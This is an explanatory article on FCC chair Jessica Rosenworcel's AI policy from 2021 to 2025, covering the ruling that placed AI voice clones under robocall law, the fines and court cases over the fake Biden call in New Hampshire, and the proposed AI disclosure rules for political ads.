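# Jessica Rosenworcel's artificial intelligence agenda as FCC chair, 2021–2025

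## What could an FCC chair do about AI, and what did Rosenworcel want to do?

Jessica Rosenworcel is an American lawyer who led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone, radio, television, satellite and cable, from January 2021 to 20 January 2025. Artificial intelligence (AI) grew from a small part of her agenda to a large one in her last two years. In 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are covered by existing law on robocalls, which are calls that a machine dials or that deliver an artificial or prerecorded voice. It fined the political consultant behind a faked call from President Biden and proposed that callers and political advertisers disclose their use of AI. Rosenworcel called herself an optimist about the technology throughout her tenure.

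Rosenworcel had already served two terms as a commissioner when Biden designated her acting chairwoman on 21 January 2021 (Michigan Media, *Jessica Rosenworcel Designated Acting FCC Chairwoman*, 2021). He made the appointment permanent that October, and on 7 December the Senate voted 68–31 to confirm her for another five-year term (S&P Global, 2021). She was the first woman to hold the post permanently, according to NYU Law's *Jessica Rosenworcel ’97 confirmed as Federal Communications Commission Chairwoman*.

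### Powers and limits

The FCC draws its authority from the Communications Act of 1934, which covers interstate and international communication by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission* (2025). The agency can therefore reach AI only where someone uses it in something the FCC already regulates, such as a phone call or a broadcast. Even then, it deals with the caller, the carrier or the station, not the company that built the model.

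The advocacy group Public Knowledge goes further, arguing in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that the FCC has never claimed authority over anything relating to AI. That is right about developers but too broad about AI in general, since Rosenworcel's FCC claimed authority over AI voices in phone calls. The limit of the FCC's authority came into question again after she left, when a presidential order asked her successor, Brendan Carr, to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models. FedScoop reported that Carr, asked whether agencies such as his could override state law on AI, said the FCC would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes".

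Five commissioners run the FCC, at most three of them from one party, and the President picks the chair from among them. The chair is also the agency's chief executive, according to *Federal Communications Commission* by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office. In practice the chair directs the staff, sets the commission's agenda and circulates drafts, but has only one of the five votes.

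For most of Rosenworcel's tenure the commission had only four members, two from each party. Late in 2021 Telecompetitor observed that it had taken up nothing that mainly one party favoured. The fifth seat stayed empty while the Senate fought over Biden's first nominee, Gigi Sohn, who eventually withdrew. Anna Gomez took the seat on 25 September 2023, which gave Rosenworcel her first Democratic majority, as TV Tech's *Anna Gomez Officially Joins FCC* noted. The three Democrats could then adopt a measure over Republican objections. The commission did not need that majority for its 2023 inquiry into AI and the airwaves, which passed 4–0 before Gomez arrived, or for its 2024 robocall ruling, which was unanimous. The majority mattered for the proposal on political advertising, which split the parties.

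The FCC's instruments differ in force. A notice of inquiry asks for information and proposes no rule. A notice of proposed rulemaking puts draft rules out for comment, but they bind nobody until the commission votes again on a final order. A declaratory ruling states how an existing law applies, so it can take effect without a new rule. Later commissions can change course. In October 2026, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the FCC was weighing a conservative group's request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those that use AI voices.

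The FCC can impose a fine but cannot by itself make anyone pay it, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The FCC first notifies the accused party and considers its answer, then issues a forfeiture order, its final decision imposing the fine. The recipient may pay and appeal, or do nothing. If the recipient does nothing, the Justice Department has five years to sue. It must then prove the case from scratch, before a jury if the defendant wants one, and the court gives no weight to the FCC's findings. Meanwhile, no interest accrues, and there is no penalty for refusing to pay. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the system 8–1 because the orders are not binding.

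The 2024 robocall ruling applied the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) to AI voices. The act restricts telemarketing, automatic dialling equipment and calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", which generally require the recipient's prior express consent. State attorneys general can sue under it for damages. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the act's definition of dialling equipment. Rosenworcel called that result "crazy" in a 2024 speech, which Radio World published in full in *Rosenworcel Calls for AI Reform at Berkeley Conference*. The decision did not change the act's wording on artificial voices, and her FCC relied on that wording.

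### Two quiet years

The FCC had little AI policy in 2021 and 2022, and what it had came through the Technological Advisory Council, an unpaid panel of outside engineers and industry representatives that can only make recommendations. Rosenworcel did not start the council's AI work. The FCC's *Federal Advisory Committee Act; Technological Advisory Council* (2020) shows that an AI working group already had a white paper ready for a meeting on 14 January 2021, a week before her appointment.

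In July 2021 Rosenworcel moved to re-establish the FCC's Technological Advisory Council for two years. *FCC to Re-Establish Technological Advisory Council, Solicits Membership Nominations* (2021), from ARRL, the national association of radio amateurs, reported that the topics she would ask it to study included 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and how AI and machine learning could improve the use and administration of the airwaves. When she named the members the following January, her remarks quoted in Telecompetitor's *FCC Sets Technological Advisory Council Membership & First Meeting* (2022) were about 6G and did not mention AI.

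The working group's slides, in the FCC's *Federal Communications Commission Technological Advisory Council Meeting* (2022), set out a charter of five items. Three were close to the agency's usual business: pilot projects, better use of the airwaves, and the safety and performance of increasingly automated networks. The other two were well outside it, covering addictive behaviour linked to content providers' use of AI and uses of AI that may modify human behaviour. The recommendations were more modest and aimed to make the agency competent in AI. The group wanted the FCC to set up a task force on AI and data analytics, hire people who understood AI, review its own data and run a series of pilots in automated spectrum sharing. The commission adopted no known AI rule, ruling or formal inquiry in those two years. Minutes from the FCC (2024) show the council still preparing AI recommendations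 in June 2024.

### The case for optimism

Rosenworcel later said that ChatGPT "woke up Washington". On 13 July 2023 she opened a workshop on AI in communications, held jointly by the FCC and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research. In *Remarks of FCC Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2023), she said she was "much more hopeful about AI than pessimistic". She acknowledged that this might sound contrarian, listed current worries (jobs, elections, prejudiced models, competition, human extinction) and then gave three reasons for her view.

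The first was spectrum, the range of radio frequencies that all wireless devices share. For decades the FCC has licensed large parts of it to particular users and left others open to anyone who follows the rules. These divisions are fixed in advance, but demand varies by the minute and by the street, so a frequency can go unused in one place while neighbouring frequencies are crowded. Rosenworcel looked forward to radios that learn which frequencies are free around them and coordinate their transmissions without a central authority. She cited a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams pitted AI-enabled radios against each other, and whose final she had watched in Los Angeles. The competition showed that the idea could work in a contest, but not that it could work across a national network.

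Her second reason was that AI could help networks repair themselves. Networks increasingly run on software, and a large wireless provider's network can produce several million performance measurements a minute, far more than staff could read. Machine learning can look for signs of a coming fault in those measurements, and the network can then reconfigure itself before customers notice. Rosenworcel had in mind storms and unforeseen technical failures, when people most need a connection.

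Rosenworcel's third example was robocalls. Phone companies already use analytics to block unwanted calls and texts, and AI could help these tools recognise and stop fraudulent traffic before a phone rings. She did not estimate how large the gain might be for any of the three.

Harold Feld, who spoke on the first panel, wrote in Wetmachine's *What is the FCC’s Role in Artificial Intelligence?* that the event was "very much about showcasing the positives of AI" and pushing back against the alarm that was driving the policy debate at the time. He still recommended it as educational.

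Rosenworcel also announced in the speech that she had sent her colleagues a draft inquiry into how much spectrum people use. The FCC hands out spectrum but does not usually collect data on its use, and relies on third parties for occasional figures. All four sitting commissioners approved the inquiry on 3 August 2023, according to an FCC release (2023). It covered "non-federal" spectrum, which Perkins Coie's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking About Commercial Spectrum Usage, AI, and Other Purposes* (2023) explains as everything outside the federal government's own allocation, including spectrum used by companies, nonprofits, and state and local bodies. Despite that headline, this was an inquiry, not a rulemaking. The FCC asked which measuring techniques were feasible, what they could and could not reveal, how the answers varied by band and service, and what legal problems a study would raise. Comments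 closed that autumn. According to Steptoe's *Commenters Discuss the Role of AI and Machine Learning*, they stressed AI's potential.

In her *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2023) on the inquiry, Rosenworcel said she wanted to know how people use the airwaves by place, frequency and time, and spoke of an "abundance agenda" for this scarce resource. She also repeated her list of worrying questions about AI, including about elections, before turning to communications, "what at this agency we know best". Less than six months later, the FCC had to deal with AI-generated robocalls about an election.

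### Voice cloning as fraud

In late January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in what sounded like Biden's voice, telling them there was no need to vote in the state's primary. Months earlier, Rosenworcel had sat through presentations on voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's voice, and found them "eerie and unnerving", though voice cloning had barely appeared in the FCC's complaint database by then. In November 2023, the commission had opened an inquiry into AI in robocalls and robotexts.

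Rosenworcel gave her fullest account of the harm in *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2024), which accompanied the robocall ruling that February. She cited Tom Hanks appearing to sell dental plans online and a "vile video" of Taylor Swift. She also described calls that seemed to come from candidates and misled people about where and when to vote, and strangers who used cloned voices to pose as grandchildren and get money from grandparents. In each case, as she saw it, a listener or viewer was deceived. She returned to the point in the September speech that Radio World published, where she said that people have learned to check the source of a surprising text, but a lifetime's experience leads them to believe their eyes and ears.

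Rosenworcel's policy on this technology targeted telephone fraud, which the FCC already had a law against. She also mentioned complaints that the technology stole from the people it imitated and threatened the livelihoods of actors and singers, but she did not base policy on them.

However, the law did not quite match her description of the harm. Under the TCPA, a call in a cloned voice is unlawful without the recipient's consent, even if the message is true. The ban on artificial voices does not cover a human mimic who dials by hand and speaks live, even if the mimic is lying. The ruling also did not cover the Hanks advertisement or the Swift video, because neither was a call.

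Rosenworcel also wanted to use AI to stop illegal calls. She said the November inquiry covered scams and, "just as important", pattern recognition that could catch illegal calls before they reach anyone. This had been the third of her reasons for optimism the previous summer, and its use was now more urgent. JD Supra reported that later in February 2024 she relaunched the FCC's Consumer Advisory Committee, a body of 28 companies, nonprofits, trade groups and individuals, to focus on AI's effects on consumers.

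### What she told Berkeley

Rosenworcel gave her most general account of AI policy on 27 September 2024 at the Berkeley Law AI Institute, an annual conference in California. In almost the same words she had used before the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, she said she was more hopeful than pessimistic and cited the several million measurements a minute. This time she added a qualification: "But I also have a law degree." Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Chairwoman an ‘Optimist’ about AI Despite Ongoing Challenges* (2024) reported her hopes alongside the $6 million penalty that the FCC had issued the day before over that call.

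Rosenworcel's hopes for AI were compatible with her penalties. The hopes concerned what operators do inside their networks, such as using AI to make them repair themselves, and the penalties concerned what callers do to the public, such as faking the President's voice. But the FCC did more about deception. That worry led to the ruling, the fines and the proposed rules, while the optimism produced a workshop, advisory reports and an inquiry, none of which changed anyone's legal position. This may be because carriers hardly need a federal ruling before they use AI to find faults. The disclosure proposals are harder to reconcile with her optimism, because they would affect honest users of AI as well as swindlers. When asked whether the advertising proposal's definition of AI might cover ordinary video editing, Rosenworcel conceded that it could use "some fine-tuning", Communications Daily's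 *Rosenworcel* reported.

She nonetheless wanted government to begin with disclosure. She argued that it would show how widely people were using generative AI and get the public used to being told, without restricting speech or technology. She also wanted early abusers punished publicly, and said federal agencies had a duty "to be noisy about their enforcement activity". This was shrewd for the FCC, which cannot itself compel payment of a fine and so depends heavily on publicity to deter abuse.

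Rosenworcel rejected the idea of a new regulator, saying, "We don't need a Department of AI." She said AI was "akin to software" and would spread through parts of the economy that many agencies already oversee, so those agencies should harmonise their policies and work together. Her experience partly supports this argument, since the FCC, as a telephone regulator, needed only weeks to apply a 1991 telephone statute to cloned voices. It is less clear who would be responsible under her plan for the AI models themselves, which the FCC has no power to regulate.

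That left Congress. Rosenworcel told the Berkeley audience it would be "useful" for the federal government to "set a standard" and then respect state work that helped to reach it. She did not say whether a state could demand more than the federal standard, and the debate has since centered on that question. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute. The leading bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since called instead for a federal floor that would override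 weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Her floor is the closest of these proposals to what Rosenworcel described.

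## How did AI voice clones come under robocall law, and what did state attorneys general contribute?

The commissioners took the first formal step towards the 2024 ruling on 15 November 2023, two months before the faked Biden calls, when they adopted an inquiry into AI in robocalls and robotexts. In the FCC's *Notice of Inquiry* (2023), they took the position that the TCPA already covered AI that generates a human voice, but wrote only that voice cloning appeared to fall under the act's existing ban.

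When Congress passed the TCPA in 1991, it concluded that artificial and recorded voices were a greater nuisance than live callers. An AI system that can answer questions and take requests to stop calling is less like a recording, and the FCC then asked whether it might be the "functional equivalent" of a live agent, a question that worried the states. The FCC also asked about watermarks in AI audio, the liability of developers whose systems lack safeguards, and whether callers should have to disclose their use of AI, an idea that became a formal proposal in August 2024.

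### The loophole the states feared

On 16 January 2024, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general, including those of Alabama, Mississippi, California and Massachusetts, filed a joint reply. They thought the FCC might end up allowing AI calls without consent. A company could argue that its software was as good as a live agent because it could hold a conversation, and then call as many people as it liked. They also feared that unscrupulous businesses would treat even the FCC's question as a "stamp of approval".

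The attorneys general asked the FCC to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. They had a precedent in the FCC's 2020 decision on soundboard technology, which lets an employee listen to a call and respond by choosing recorded clips. Companies had argued that this amounted to a conversation between two people, and the FCC rejected the argument. The California Attorney General's office, in *Attorney General Bonta Advocates for Consumer Protections Against AI-Generated Robocalls* (2024), cited federal figures showing more than $1.13 billion in reported losses from fraudulent calls and texts in 2022.

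### What the ruling decided

The fake Biden calls went out five days later. On 31 January Rosenworcel announced a proposal to "make AI voice-generated robocalls illegal", as quoted in the law firm Cooley's *FCC* (2024). The commissioners unanimously adopted a declaratory ruling on 2 February, which took effect when the FCC released it on 8 February. The Biden calls probably affected the ruling's speed more than its content, since the commission had set out most of its position in November.

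The TCPA restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but does not define the term. In its *Declaratory Ruling* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the message, even if the clone imitates a real person. It cited a federal appeals court that in 2023 had described artificial voices as including human-sounding speech generated by AI. If an AI system plays recorded messages instead, the voice is prerecorded and the same restrictions apply.

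The FCC accepted that some AI calls would neither deceive nor annoy anyone. But Congress had found in 1991 that people considered automated calls a nuisance whatever their content, so the FCC let people choose whether to receive AI calls.

The Biden message was a recording, so the TCPA restricted it as a prerecorded voice whether or not AI had produced it. The ruling therefore mattered less to those calls than its timing suggests. The attorneys general had raised the harder case of software that composes and speaks its replies during the call, with no recording and no human speaker. The FCC cited their comments when it wrote that the TCPA allows no exception for technology that claims to be equivalent to a live agent. USTelecom, a trade association for phone companies, had also asked for a clear statement that the act applied, and no commenter opposed the FCC's conclusions, so the attorneys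 general do not deserve all the credit for the ruling.

In its inquiry, the FCC had asked whether software that alters a live speaker's voice always produces an artificial voice, and whether a rule on this might harm people with disabilities who use such tools. It answered neither question in its ruling. Its main reason for calling a cloned voice artificial was that nobody is speaking, which does not obviously apply to software that alters a live speaker's voice. The FCC also limited its conclusion to "current" AI technologies, although the attorneys general had asked it to cover any type that generates a human voice.

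### Consent, exemptions and the word "illegal"

The TCPA requires prior express consent, which must be in writing if the call advertises or sells something. The caller must also say at the start who is responsible for the call, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out of future ones. The FCC kept the existing exemptions from consent for emergency calls and for certain calls already exempted by FCC rule, such as a limited number of noncommercial calls to a home landline. Political calls to mobile phones generally need consent, but the request that the FCC was weighing in October 2026 would waive that requirement, according to the Associated Press.

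The FCC headlined its announcement "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". Lawyers who advise businesses objected to this reading. Squire Patton Boggs (2024) pointed out that the ruling did not ban the use of AI, contrary to media reports. Fenwick's *Telemarketing in the Age of AI* told companies they could still use the technology to sell by phone if they first got written consent.

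The lawyers had read the law correctly. The FCC had placed AI voices under the same restrictions as other artificial voices, and Rosenworcel described such calls in her own statement as illegal "unless callers have obtained prior express consent". The headline was therefore mostly accurate for scams, because scammers do not usually ask permission, but wrong for calls from a pharmacy or bank whose customers have agreed to automated calls.

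The TCPA provides $500 for each violation, and the court may double or treble that if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc set out these figures in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), in a suit over the Biden calls. A company that used an AI voice to call 1,000 mobile phones once each, without consent or an exemption, would therefore owe $500,000, or up to $1.5 million if it acted willfully or knowingly.

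Each of the 1,000 recipients could sue, but only for $500 to $1,500, which would rarely justify the cost of a lawyer unless many of them sued together. A state attorney general can sue over a pattern of such calls on behalf of the state's residents, for the same amount per violation. If 400 of the phones belonged to people in one state, its attorney general could seek $200,000 to $600,000. The FCC could also impose a fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned clients about action by consumers, the FCC and the states.

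### What the states gained

Congress gave states the power to sue over artificial voices in the TCPA, before the FCC's February 2024 ruling. Rosenworcel sometimes overstated the ruling's effect. In September 2024 she said that it "gives our state colleagues the right" to pursue the people behind these calls and seek damages. Her fellow Democrat Geoffrey Starks was more exact in his statement on the ruling, which spoke of giving the states "certainty". After the ruling, an attorney general suing over an AI voice could cite the FCC's reading of the act instead of arguing from scratch that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial.

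The FCC also had memoranda of understanding with states that let the two sides share evidence and coordinate robocall investigations. By Rosenworcel's count, 48 attorneys general had signed by February 2024 and 49 by that September. The memoranda do not give anyone new legal powers, and they are separate from the privacy and data protection agreements that the FCC made with a smaller number of states.

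### The New Hampshire investigation

The FCC and state attorneys general used this cooperation in the case of the Biden calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who says he has worked on campaigns in 38 states, was behind the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote a script that included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and on 20 January 2024 sent it to an acquaintance, a street magician, who cloned the voice with ElevenLabs software and received $150.

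Kramer sent the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, which placed 9,581 calls the next evening through a related firm, Life Corporation. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. He later told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number. Within minutes, confused recipients began phoning the former chair, who reported the robocalls to the New Hampshire attorney general's office the next morning.

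The phone industry's tracing group found that Lingo Telecom, a Texas company, had put some of the calls onto the network. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told other carriers they could block its traffic if Lingo did not comply within 48 hours. The same day, New Hampshire ordered Life Corporation to stop violating state election law, and a joint robocall task force of 51 attorneys general sent the company a separate demand. On 29 February, three days after Kramer publicly admitted responsibility, FCC and New Hampshire investigators interviewed him together.

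In May the FCC proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo, and New Hampshire announced criminal charges against Kramer. Fortune (2024) reported more than two dozen charges and said the FCC described the proposed fine as its first involving generative AI.

### Fines for false caller ID

Neither penalty rested on the AI ruling, although the case became known for AI. The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids making a call display a false number (spoofing) with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. In its announcement, the FCC (2024) used "deepfake" in the headline but said that Kramer faced the fine for "apparent spoofing violations".

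The FCC wrote that a violation of this act does not depend on what the caller says, and it cited the AI ruling only as background. It could have fined Kramer for spoofing even if he had hired a human impressionist. It might also have been able to use the TCPA, under which it had fined the people behind an earlier voter-suppression robocall more than $5 million in 2023.

The FCC said Kramer's use of AI to clone the President's voice warranted a larger fine. It started from $1,000 per call, its usual figure for mass spoofing, and doubled it because he had acted deliberately and egregiously and had caused substantial harm. Investigators had confirmed that 3,000 of the 9,581 calls displayed the false number, and the commission proposed a fine of $2,000 for each, or $6 million in total. Counting every call at the same rate would have produced a fine of about $19 million. Kramer sent no substantive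 reply to the proposed fine, and the commission made it final on 26 September 2024, with the Republican Nathan Simington dissenting.

The case against Lingo concerned STIR/SHAKEN, the system telephone companies use to vouch for the number shown on a call. A carrier gives a call an A, the highest rating, when it knows the customer and has verified that the customer may use the number. It gives a B when it knows the customer but has not verified their right to use the number, and a C when it has no relationship with the caller.

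Lingo gave an A rating to 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo relied on a certification from Life Corporation, its own past checks on that company and 16 years of the company's traffic. It did not check further whether Life Corporation's customers had any right to the number. The false ratings mattered because other carriers use such ratings to judge how much to trust a call.

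Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half the proposed fine, payable in four instalments over a year. It admitted the facts about how it had rated the calls and nothing else. The compliance terms run for three years, until August 2027:

- Lingo may give an A only when it has itself assigned the number to the caller.
- It must check the identity of customers who buy its internet calling lines, using documents such as government records or leases, and confirm that they have no record of robocall violations.
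- It must make similar checks on other carriers before passing on their calls.
- It may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash as payment for carrying calls.
- It must appoint a compliance officer, train its staff, file regular reports and tell the FCC of any breach within 15 days.

The settlement's terms may do more against future fakes than the fine on Kramer, because they apply before a call goes out and do not require anyone to detect AI. But they bind only one carrier. In June 2024 Rosenworcel had asked telephone companies what they were doing to stop AI-generated robocalls, but that request placed no new duties on them.

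### A criminal acquittal and a civil judgment

In June 2025, a Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer of all state charges, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had been charged with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and could have faced decades in prison if convicted.

Kramer did not deny arranging the calls. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he argued that the voter-suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The national Democratic Party had not approved its date, and Biden was not on the ballot. Kramer also testified that he wanted to warn the country about AI, calling it "my one good deed this year".

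Kramer's conduct at the time fits poorly with that explanation. The FCC found that the next morning he texted the magician a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh". He kept silent for a month, until the magician went to the press and said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

The people who received the calls fared better in the civil suit. The League of Women Voters and three voters sued Kramer and the three companies in federal court under the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act and New Hampshire election law. The companies settled, and in May 2025 the court approved an agreement with Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025). Kramer never answered the suit, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment.

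Saint-Marc recommended that they receive it. On the TCPA claim, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire relied only on the text of the statute, not on the FCC's AI ruling. Kramer had not dialled the numbers himself, but he was liable for the calls that companies made on his behalf. Each voter was due $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under state law, and Saint-Marc trebled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. She relied on the FCC's findings in the $6 million case as evidence of this.

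Judge Steven McAuliffe approved the recommendation on 20 November 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Order*, 2025). The court also barred Kramer from similar conduct anywhere in the country. The decision is a weaker precedent than the League's description of it as "critical" suggests, because Kramer did not contest the case and Saint-Marc assumed without deciding that private parties can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act.

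In December 2025 Kramer said he would not pay the voters their $22,500, Insurance Journal reported. He had also refused to pay the FCC's $6 million fine.

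## Why did she want AI use disclosed in calls and political ads, and what became of the proposals?

Communications Daily reported from the Berkeley conference in September 2024 that Rosenworcel hoped disclosure rules would create a "legal and social norm" under which the public "expects to be told" about AI.

In the speech that Radio World published, she presented the idea as an update of an old practice. Broadcasters have had to keep a public file since the 1930s, and it now shows who bought each campaign ad, what they paid and when it ran. The FCC later extended the requirement to cable and satellite companies and moved the files online, and candidates now say on air that they approve their ads. A notice about AI use would add to these disclosures, and the FCC would not judge whether an ad was true.

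The comparison is limited because viewers can learn whose interests an ad serves from the buyer's name, whereas a notice about AI describes how the ad was made, which matters mainly if the result is misleading. Rosenworcel also cited a Pew survey in which Americans were concerned, by 82 to 7, that AI content would spread misinformation during the campaign. The survey did not show that notices would help people recognise fakes.

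### A notice for political ads

On 22 May 2024, Rosenworcel sent her colleagues a draft proposal on disclosing AI use in political ads and announced it in the FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024). She showed no sign of dropping it at a House hearing on 9 July, according to Communications Daily's *Rosenworcel Not Dropping FCC's Bulk Billing, AI Ad Disclosure Bids* (2024). The commission approved the proposal 3–2 on party lines on 10 July and released it on 25 July.

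The FCC's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would define "AI-generated content" as any image, audio or video that a "computational technology or other machine-based system" has generated and that shows a person's appearance, speech or conduct, or "an event, circumstance, or situation". The definition would specifically include human-sounding AI voices and human-looking AI actors but would not be limited to them, and it would cover content whether or not it was deceptive. According to the law firm Pillsbury, eleven states already had laws on deepfakes in political ads, and most state disclosure rules applied only to deceptive AI.

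A station that agreed to run a political ad would have to tell the buyer about the rule and ask whether the ad contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would air a notice just before or during the ad and post the same notice in its online political file. The rules would cover ads for candidates at every level of government and ads on political issues.

If a Senate candidate recorded a real speech in an empty studio and her campaign added an AI-generated picture of a closed factory behind her, the definition would cover the picture because it is a generated image that depicts a situation. The station would ask whether the ad contained AI-generated content, the campaign would say yes, and viewers would hear or read that the message "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". If the station used text, the letters would have to be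 at least 4% of the TV picture's height and stay up for at least four seconds. Viewers would not learn that only the factory was generated, and an ad with a wholly faked speech by her opponent would carry the same words.

If the campaign said the ad contained no AI, the station could accept that answer and air no notice. The system relied on advertisers' honesty, although the makers of a malicious deepfake would have the most reason to lie. The FCC asked commenters what should happen if the buyer did not reply, or if a "credible third party" later told the station that the ad did contain AI.

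The rules would cover radio and television stations, and also cable operators and satellite television and radio companies when they carry programming they control. They would also cover companies that send programs from American studios to foreign stations for broadcast back into the country. Streaming services and social media were outside the FCC's authority, so the campaign could post the factory ad online without any notice.

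Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, called the definition "no standard at all". He thought almost every modern ad used computing to depict something, and predicted that lawyers would tell their clients to put the notice on everything. Pillsbury thought that even using AI to adjust a video's contrast would count. That is debatable, since adjusting footage is not obviously the same as generating it, but the FCC had not distinguished between the two.

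In the proposal, the FCC called its definition "straightforward and simple to apply". By September, many commenters had complained that it would cover nearly everything made on a computer, and Rosenworcel was less sure of it. She conceded at Berkeley that it could use fine-tuning. She also said that the FCC had made it broad on purpose and wanted comments on this kind of problem.

### The dispute with the FEC

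The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers federal campaign finance law, and its Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, thought Rosenworcel was intruding on its work. In a June 2024 letter, he warned her of "irreconcilable conflicts" between the agencies that might end up in court, Newsday reported. The FEC's Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, supported the proposal and wrote to Rosenworcel that no single agency had the jurisdiction or capacity to handle the whole issue.

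Carr made the fuller legal case. He cited a 1988 appeals court decision that the Postal Service could not impose its own disclaimers on mail soliciting political contributions, because Congress had left such matters to the FEC. He argued that Congress had given the FCC only narrow duties in this field, such as ensuring that candidates get equal access to airtime and that stations disclose who paid for an ad. He added that courts would no longer defer to the FCC's reasonable readings of unclear statutes, because the Supreme Court had ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in June 2024.

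For its authority, the FCC pointed to its general power to make rules in the public interest and its long-standing policy that broadcasters are responsible for what they air. It had used that power before, including to adopt rules on broadcast contests. But it asked commenters whether this was enough. It acknowledged in the Federal Register text that the general power does not extend to cable operators, and that the more specific law on political broadcasting imposes programming duties only for candidates' ads, not issue ads.

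Rosenworcel replied that the FEC's authority over campaigns covers only candidates for federal office, not state and local elections or independent issue campaigns. She said in Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024) that the FCC could fill those gaps on the air while the FEC dealt with federal candidates' online ads. Her reply answers the charge of duplication for state races and issue ads, but not for federal candidates' broadcast ads. It also does not show that Congress gave the FCC the power the FEC lacks.

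Rosenworcel said at Berkeley that the FCC could manage without judicial deference after *Loper Bright* because its decisions are often very technical and involve economists and engineers as well as lawyers. That argument is stronger for the FCC's work on spectrum than for a rule about political ads.

The two sides debated the question again that October, according to Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads*. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chair, said that basing AI notices on the FCC's power over sponsorship disclosure was like letting the Federal Reserve regulate political ads because people buy them with money. Chris Lewis, head of Public Knowledge, answered that the proposal was a narrow update of broadcasters' existing disclosure duties.

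### Free speech, timing and streaming

The free-speech group FIRE opposed the proposal in comments by Cornrevere, Terr and Coleman (2024), who wrote that the FCC's "reach exceeds its grasp". Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, called the plan "deeply concerning" and pointed to the FCC's own remark that AI could help small campaigns reach more people.

A required notice raises a constitutional problem because it attaches the government's words to political speech. The FCC replied that it was not banning anything and quoted the Supreme Court's view that disclosure is less restrictive than broader regulation of speech. It thought the rules would pass even strict scrutiny, the hardest test, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. The broad definition weakens that claim, because a rule that treats a factory backdrop and a faked speech alike is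 not narrowly aimed at deception.

Federal law also bars stations from censoring candidates' ads. Carr did not see how a station could turn away a candidate who failed to disclose the use of AI. The FCC had asked whether a station would meet its obligation by asking about AI use, even if it got no answer. That would largely remove the conflict, but it would let a candidate avoid the notice by staying silent.

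More broadly, Carr feared that the FCC had revived a 1960 policy statement, under which broadcasters were expected to eliminate false or misleading material, and could use it to become the "speech police". According to Neenan (2024), in *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*, Lewis pointed out that the proposal did not threaten any broadcaster's licence.

Rosenworcel hoped to have the rules in place before the November 2024 election (Swenson, 2024, *FCC introduces effectively toothless proposal that would regulate AI everywhere except streaming*). Carr objected that the FCC would still be taking comments in September, when some states begin early voting. He also suggested a partisan motive, citing the Democratic National Committee's endorsement of a similar petition to the FEC and press reports that Democrats were nervous about falling behind Republicans in using AI. Rosenworcel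 said it was "not remotely accurate" that she was trying to disadvantage Republicans. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, the advocacy group that had filed the petition, said undisclosed deepfakes helped no party and noted that the state laws had come from bipartisan efforts.

Carr's claim about the timetable was better supported than his claim about motives. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also said the FCC could not finish before the election, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US Senate committee rejects effort to bar AI disclosure rules* (2024). But Carr had contributed to the delay. In October he listed the time he had taken to cast his own vote among the reasons it was now too late, Neenan reported.

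The objection that the rules would not cover streaming or online ads was harder to answer. Nathan Simington, the other Republican commissioner, said the rules would give advertisers "yet another small reason" to move to streaming. Pillsbury warned that people who saw notices on television would assume that online ads without them contained no AI. Rosenworcel's spokesman told Swenson that the proposal went as far as the FCC's jurisdiction allowed. But Pillsbury's warning applies to Rosenworcel's case for a social norm, because the more people came to expect a notice, the more an unlabelled online fake could mislead them.

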